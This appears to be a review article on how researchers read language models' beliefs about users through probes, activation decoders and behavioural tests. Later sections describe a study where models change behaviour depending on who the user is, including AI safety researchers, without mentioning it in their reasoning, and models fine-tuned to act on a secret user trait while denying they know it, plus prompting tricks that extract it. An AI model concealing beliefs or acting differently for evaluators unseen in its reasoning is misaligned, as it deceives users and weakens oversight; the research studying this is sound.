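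Their next experiment is closer to user traits. They taught Llama about invented people whose countries and tastes matched the stereotypes associated with their names, and a decoder named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the traits among the people and taught a fresh model the new facts, the decoder's accuracy fell to 3%. The decoder had apparently been inferring the country from the name rather than from what the model had learned.

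In a reversed version of the experiment, only the decoder was trained on facts about a set of invented people. When it read activations from a model that had not been trained on those facts, it still gave the "correct" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the trait. Each trait had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses explain some of these answers, but a decoder that only reported what the model had learned would have had no basis for any of them.

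Agreement with revealed beliefs partly answers this objection, because it shows that the decoder's output follows the model's guess even when the guess is wrong. But the decoder began as a copy of the model and has the same stereotypes, so it would tend to make the same mistakes if it worked from the same words. It could therefore have shared the model's error in 12% of conversations either by reading the model's guess or by making its own guess from the words.

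The decoder matched revealed beliefs about gender in PRISM better than the model's own answers to direct questions did, even though the model had the full text. This counts against the idea that the decoder only repeats what the model would infer from the text. But models may avoid naming a user's gender, and the decoder was trained to answer such questions. A fairer comparison is a copy of the model trained on the same questions and answers but given the text instead of the activations. Its score would be a wording floor for the decoder.

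Choi and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they have released their datasets, trained decoders and code, so others could run it. Transluce's public list of models includes one named "15_to_0", the study's name for the single-layer design.

Interventions provide better evidence because they can change the model's answer without changing the user's words. Choi and colleagues traced which neurons, the individual units within a layer, most influenced the country the model wrote in an infobox. They selected 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea, and set them to increasingly extreme values while the model read a message from a user from a different country. As the France neurons' values rose, for example, the model became more likely to write "France", and the decoder's answers followed reasonably closely. The single-layer decoder did as well as the all-layer one,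 and neither had trained on such edits.

A decoder that used only the user's original words would have given the same answer regardless of the edit, so the result rules out the simplest version of the objection. But the decoder could still be inferring the country from what the edit adds. Raising the France neurons may change the activations in much the same way as mentioning Paris would, and the decoder could infer France from that change.

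Suppressing the South Korea neurons for the kimchi user would be a more revealing test. Once the model stops writing "South Korea", a decoder that reads the model's inference should also stop giving that answer, but one that infers the country from the word "kimchi" should continue.

Limiting the decoder to a short list of concepts, as *Predictive Concept Decoders* does, doesn't prevent it from recovering the text. There are about 2^196 ways to choose a token's 16 concepts from 32,768, and Llama's vocabulary has only about 2^17 tokens, so the list for a single token could identify that token and some of the words before it. Many of the published concept descriptions name particular words.

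### Choosing between a probe and a decoder

| | Linear probe | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One trait, with the values in its training data | Any trait the researcher can ask about, with uneven accuracy |
| Cost | Labelled examples for each trait, and a few thousand weights to fit | A large set of questions and answers, and a second language model to train and run |
| Ease of checking | A text classifier gives the floor, and the direction is available for steering and ablation | Needs a text-only copy for comparison and edits to the activations |
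| Risk of invention | Can give a wrong score but can't add details | Can give a fluent, specific and false answer |

Labelling accounted for much of the cost of Choi and colleagues' decoders. GPT-4.1-mini judged two answers to each of 399,232 prompts, up to ten times per answer. That is almost 8 million questions at most, not counting the runs without a system prompt. Training took one H100 graphics processor for the smaller decoder and eight for the larger one. A probe for one trait costs far less, but probing for 80 traits requires a separate set of labels for each.

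Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that decoders often make things up or give answers too vague to be wrong. They partly blame the original LatentQA dataset, whose questions are about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain. Training on such questions may reward guessing. Replacing the dataset helped more than any of their other changes, but their improved decoder still frequently invents details.

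A simple safeguard against wrong answers is to ask the decoder the same question several times and keep only answers that are consistent. In a task where the decoder had to name a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted words were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. This may work less well for questions about users, because a decoder that labels every user male will give the same answer all ten times, even when it is wrong.

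Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. One decoder in their tests tended to answer "no" to everything, which gave it 50% accuracy at detecting flattery. Its probabilities for "yes" and "no" still separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. A researcher who asks "Does the model think this user is a novice?" should therefore compare the probability of "yes" across users rather than rely on the answer.

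A decoder's failure to mention a trait is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information in an activation from the part that a decoder can put into words, and describes decoders that miss particular concepts. A probe trained to detect the trait might still find it.

Bauer and colleagues also gave their decoders extra training on narrow tasks and found that they consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. They recommend using decoders for complex, open-ended questions instead. The two tools work well in sequence for studying how a model represents its user. If a decoder's answers repeatedly indicate that the model represents a user as a nurse, a researcher can collect conversations labelled with the occupations the model infers, train a probe for "nurse", and test the probe's direction by steering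 and ablation.

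## Whether a reading amounts to a belief

Suppose a probe classifies the user as an adult at the end of a conversation. When a researcher asks the model for the user's age group, it answers "child", but the weekend activities it suggests would suit a fifteen-year-old.

The probe's reading may not be what the model really thinks, even when it conflicts with the model's answer. The probe could be picking up wording, the answer could be a habit, and the model's suggestions could be ones it gives everybody. Deciding which of these, if any, is the model's belief requires a standard for belief. One standard is whether an internal representation plays the role of a belief. Another is only how well a supposed belief predicts what the model does.

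### Four standards for an internal belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The paper focuses on factual sentences, which a model might internally mark as true or false, so the standards need some adapting to apply to a representation of a user's age.

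*Accuracy* means that the readings are mostly right where the model ought to be right. For an age probe, that includes conversations where the user says "I'm 16" or plans to retire next spring, but not ones about boiling an egg. Herrmann and Levinstein require beliefs to be true, not merely reasonable, partly because truth is easier to test. That may not hold for user traits, because the conversation contains most of the model's evidence about the user, and a researcher can have people read it and record what a sensible reader would guess.

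Accuracy alone doesn't show that a reading amounts to a belief, because the probe may be tracking another property that coincides with the right answer. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes for truth whose training sentences contained no negations. On common facts, adding negated sentences lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. An age probe would have the same fault if "I'm not a pensioner yet" raised its reading for "older adult".

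*Coherence* means that the readings roughly obey logic and probability, and don't depend on phrasing. "I turned sixteen last month" and "my sixteenth birthday was last month" should give the same reading. A probe with one class per age group can output probabilities that add up to 100% simply because of its formula, so agreement between separately trained probes is more informative. For example, one probe should not output "child" while another outputs "married with a mortgage" for the same user. But a probe that measured how closely a user resembles a stereotypical teenager could also give coherent readings, so coherence alone doesn't show that a reading is a belief either.

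*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading works across subjects. A direction for age should work whether the conversation is about homework, medicine or pensions, and whether users state their age or only hint at it. The evidence for user traits is mixed. Probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on stated traits did badly on natural conversations, but Chen and colleagues' gender probe, trained on role-played users, also worked on Reddit data. Herrmann and Levinstein report a similar problem with truth, whose direction seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

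*Use* means that the model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to produce its output. Steering experiments provide some evidence of this for several user traits. But output depends on a system's aims as well as its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both a system that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, though the two behave very differently. A model that represents a user as fourteen might recommend a different film than it would to an adult and still decline to guess her age, so the refusal alone doesn't show that the model lacks the belief.

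They also discuss the philosopher Harding's criterion that a representation must be able to be wrong. They consider it redundant for truth, but it is worth keeping for user traits, because a reading that matches the model's mistake, as with the man who was offered dresses, is more informative than many correct ones.

By these standards, the published user probes do best on use and, at least with role-played users, on accuracy. Their uniformity is doubtful, and the studies hardly test coherence.

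### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. Economists often infer a person's beliefs from the bets she accepts, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not have preferences.

Interpretationists take the opposite view, that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and holds that belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 3 probability judgements and 13 decisions, such as whether to vote a player out.

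They then tried to explain all 16 outputs with a single number for each case, *z*, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, with logit(*x*) = log(*x* / (1 − *x*)), they assumed

logit(probability of "yes") = *α* + *β* logit(*z*), with *β* > 0

The condition on *β* means a stronger belief that someone is the werewolf can't make a vote against him less likely. Without such limits, one number could in principle encode any behaviour. The average stated probability sets the scale of *z*. The account was tested by inferring *z* from some of the outputs and using it to predict the others.

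For the strongest models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The predictions also stayed accurate for domains and ways of posing a decision that were not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

The same approach could explain part of the opening disagreement, although none of these cases concerned the user. Suppose a user asks for party drinks, and *z* is the model's degree of belief that the user is under 18. If giving a minor a cocktail recipe is four times as bad as withholding one from an adult, the model should leave alcohol out whenever *z* is above 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. With *β* set to 2 and *α* to 2.77, the model leaves alcohol out half the time when *z* is 0.2, 75% of the time when *z* is 0.3, and 16% of the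 time when *z* is 0.1.

If the probability that the user is a minor is 0.3, "adult" is a better guess than "minor", but advice suited to a teenager is still sensible. The reading and the advice could therefore come from the same belief. The answer "child" doesn't fit that belief, because if "adult" and "older adult" share the other 0.7, one of them has at least 0.35, and "child" has at most 0.3.

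There is a good case for the behavioural view. It applies to models whose activations outsiders can't inspect, and it is much like the way people attribute beliefs to each other. It also treats each output as a noisy measurement, so one odd answer doesn't overturn the rest. The objection about bets now looks weaker. In Smolin and Wilder's comparison of framings, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved much the same whether they described a decision as a probability threshold, a set of costs or a bet. Weaker models often needed more confidence before taking the bet.

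The main objection is that *z* need not represent a person. Suppose every answer depends directly on how many school-related words the conversation contains. One number per conversation would then predict all the answers, even though the model represents only vocabulary. An interpretationist could reply that the model still believes the user is young, because attributing that belief to it predicts its answers. But the prediction would fail for a teacher preparing a lesson, whose conversation is full of the same words. The behavioural test is therefore more convincing when the conversations are more varied. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

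The method gives user probes a better target than a single answer does, whoever is right about the word "belief". One stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive performance of a *z* inferred from all the other outputs in the best models, but much less in weak ones. Most research on user probes uses small models, so a probe whose labels come from one question may learn to predict an unreliable answer.

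A belief can also belong to a particular run rather than to the model in general. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. If guesses about users vary in the same way, a probe that reads the end of the user's message, before any reasoning, will give the same reading for runs that reach different conclusions.

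### How readings change over a conversation

Beliefs normally persist until there is a reason to change them. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require this of language models, but suggest that it may be reasonable within a conversation. For example, a reading of the user's age should stay the same when the user asks about bread, but change when somebody else takes over the keyboard.

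*Reading Between the Prompts* tested whether readings persist after a user states a trait and then talks about neutral things for six rounds. In Llama, the probes still identified the stated group in over 90% of conversations for every trait. In OLMo, the figure for age fell to 67%. The researchers also checked which group the model gave the highest probability as a completion of "I think the age of this user is". For all three models, this was still the stated age group in about 90% of conversations.

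In OLMo, the probe did worse than the model's completions, so the mismatch probably comes from the probe. It was trained only on introductions, and it had a "no information" option that the completion measure lacked. A researcher with only the probe might have concluded that OLMo had stopped representing its users' ages.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* examined what happens when the user changes. The author trained age probes for Llama-3.2-3B on 600 of the role-played chats from the dashboard study. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote 96 conversations with five user messages each, in which a person from a different age group took over at the third message. The change was explicit in half of them, for example when a boy went to bed and his mother introduced herself. In the other half it was unannounced, and a child's question about a brontosaurus might be followed by a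 memo about project deadlines.

The probe's reading switched almost immediately after an announced change of user. After an unannounced change, it took 0 to 2 further turns on average, depending on the new user's age group. A text classifier applied to the latest message might switch just as quickly, because a memo about deadlines uses different words from a story about a dinosaur. The switch may therefore not mean that the model revised its view of the user, though it looks that way.

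In every conversation where the user changed to an adolescent, the probe's reading changed at once, and the post describes this as especially fast recognition. But the probe may just tend to output "adolescent" when the evidence is mixed, which would produce the same result. In one conversation that changed from a child to an adult without an announcement, the probe still output "adolescent" at the adult's second message, although no adolescent had taken part.

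The author also asked the model to choose the user's age group from "child, adolescent, adult, older adult". It overwhelmingly answered "child", so it did well on conversations with children and badly on the rest. Moving the question to the start of the conversation didn't help. The model also did poorly when it had to answer with a random six-character code for the right age group.

The post concludes that the model has knowledge it can't easily express. That may be true, but the format could account for part of the result. "Child" was the first option in the list, and when a reply named several groups, the author counted the first one. A reply that repeated the options before choosing "adult" would therefore count as "child". The codes also test whether the model can look up a random string, as well as what it knows about the user. A simple control would be to tell the model the user's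 age and check whether it can produce the right code.

Steering the activations towards the correct age group improved both kinds of answer, which the post describes as unlocking latent knowledge. But the researcher used the correct answer to choose the vector, so a model with no latent knowledge of the user's age could improve in the same way.

This informal forum experiment tested one small model and one trait, with 48 conversations for each kind of change. The author describes the datasets as limited, and a reader suggested that the topic and the added sentence might have influenced the probe. The experiment usefully illustrates how readings and answers can differ, but it is weak evidence about why they do.

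### Effects that the reasoning leaves out

Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, which is another place to look for a belief about the user. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, compared this reasoning with the models' behaviour and used no probes.

The researchers tested Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which can place the user's email address in the model's context. They supplied 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same affiliations, 70 celebrities and 70 members of the general public. The tasks were unrelated to the user. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, or respond to a borderline harmful request.

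Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower for the well-known AI figures than for the general population. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests about equally often for both groups.

Some individuals had much larger effects. Confidence fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Claude was 14 points more likely to do so with the linguist Emily Bender. These figures measure how a model responds to a name and are not evidence about the people themselves.

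A judge model found that Claude's reasoning explicitly mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The true rate may be higher, because the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning. But the drop in confidence was nearly as large when they switched reasoning off, so the effect doesn't depend on unseen reasoning about the user.

The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 of them, significantly so in 16. The reasoning mentioned the user 64% of the time for GLM-4.6 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, but under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. Zhong and colleagues worry that the behaviour is becoming harder to monitor. The decline isn't universal, though, since the rate was 63% for the recent Gemini 3.5 Flash.

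What the models believe about these users is less clear. The name and email address are in the context, so a model doesn't have to infer who the user is. When asked what it knew about the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people. It can therefore report who it recognises, and omitting this from its reasoning about a dilemma doesn't amount to denying it.

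Recognition may not be the whole explanation either. In a repeat of the study on GLM-5.2, Askell ranked 45th, and the second-largest effect came from an invented person with an address at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The affiliation may have mattered, or the ranking may partly reflect chance, since each identity had only one response per question. The study is good evidence that a user's identity can change a model's behaviour without appearing in its reasoning, but showing that a belief about the user causes the change would require looking inside the models.

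### Models trained to deny what they know

In all of these studies, nobody knows for certain what the model believes. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by training models with a known secret. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions whose answers suited a user of one gender. For example, one version recommended 18 mg of iron a day, the usual figure for women aged 19 to 50, and another recommended 8 mg. They used further examples to train the models to refuse when users asked about their own gender. The models learned to choose answers that fitted the assigned gender while denying that they knew it.

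A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, then guessed the gender from a direct question about the secret, the reply, and the output of one method for uncovering the secret. The table shows how often it guessed correctly.

| Extra information for the guesser | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Words closest to the activations | 58% |
| Words the model's middle layers favour as the next word | 66% |
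| Descriptions of the model's active internal features | 87% |
| The model's completion of a reply that the researchers had begun | 95% |
| The model's completion of a message written as the user | 98% |

The internal methods worked, but two variants of questioning worked better. One began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. The other had the model write the user's next message, such as a guess at the secret. The refusals may occur mainly when the model writes a whole reply as the assistant.

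The feature descriptions came from a sparse autoencoder. They gave the guesser no advantage when the researchers took them from the original Gemma, so the information came from the training and not from the questions. But lists of words related to the same features raised the guesser's accuracy only to 61%, so its accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers presented the internal information.

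Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker internal results by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its activations during the refusal may contain no sign of it. If a probe detects nothing while the model denies knowing the user's gender, that result isn't good evidence that the denial is true. The researcher should also take readings while the model answers a question for which gender matters, such as the one about iron.

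The experiment doesn't show how well an ordinary user probe would do. A linear probe has to be trained on examples that differ, and each model had the same secret about every user. The secret is more like an assumption about the default user than an inference from what a user has said.

Making the test realistic was also difficult. In an earlier draft, the researchers didn't mix unrelated chats into the training data, so the narrow training biased the activations towards the secret and made the internal methods look unrealistically effective. They caution that secrets which arise in more complex training may be harder to find.

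### What a mismatch shows

If a probe's reading doesn't match the model's answer, the two don't measure the same thing. Finding out why takes further tests, because several ordinary causes can produce the same mismatch that concealment would.

| Possible cause | What the researcher would find |
|---|---|
| The probe reads wording or falls back on a default | The reading adds nothing to a text classifier when predicting the model's advice |
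| The format of the question determines the answer | Reordering the options changes the answer |
| The model has learned not to discuss personal traits | It declines even after the user has stated the trait |
| The model retrieves the trait only when relevant | The reading appears during related tasks and disappears during the refusal |
| The model is concealing its guess | It acts on the guess but gives a different answer, and the difference depends on who would learn the truth |

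*Reading Between the Prompts* gives an example of learned reticence. Some of the models it tested encoded a user's stated identity in their activations but avoided repeating it when the user asked. Hiding the information would have served no purpose, since the user had supplied it herself. Llama-2-Chat's refusal to guess users' genders in most conversations could have a similar cause.

Even acting on a trait while denying knowledge of it isn't enough to show that a model intends to deceive. Cywiński and colleagues' models do both, and a denial such as "I have no information about your gender" is false. But a few hundred training examples are enough to explain the denials, even if the models don't aim to mislead the user. Evidence of such an aim would have to show that a model's answer depends on the answer's likely effect. For example, a model might report the user's age correctly when the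 answer has no consequences, but say "child" when "adult" would oblige it to do something it otherwise avoids.

In the opening case, the researcher could first reorder the age groups in the question and ask it about many different users. If the model answers "child" for nearly all of them, the answer is little evidence about this user. She could then infer a degree of belief from a range of the model's other answers and check whether the probe's reading rises and falls with it across conversations. If it does, and steering along the probe's direction changes those answers as expected, there is good reason to think the reading measures the model's belief about the user's age, whatever answer the model gives when asked.
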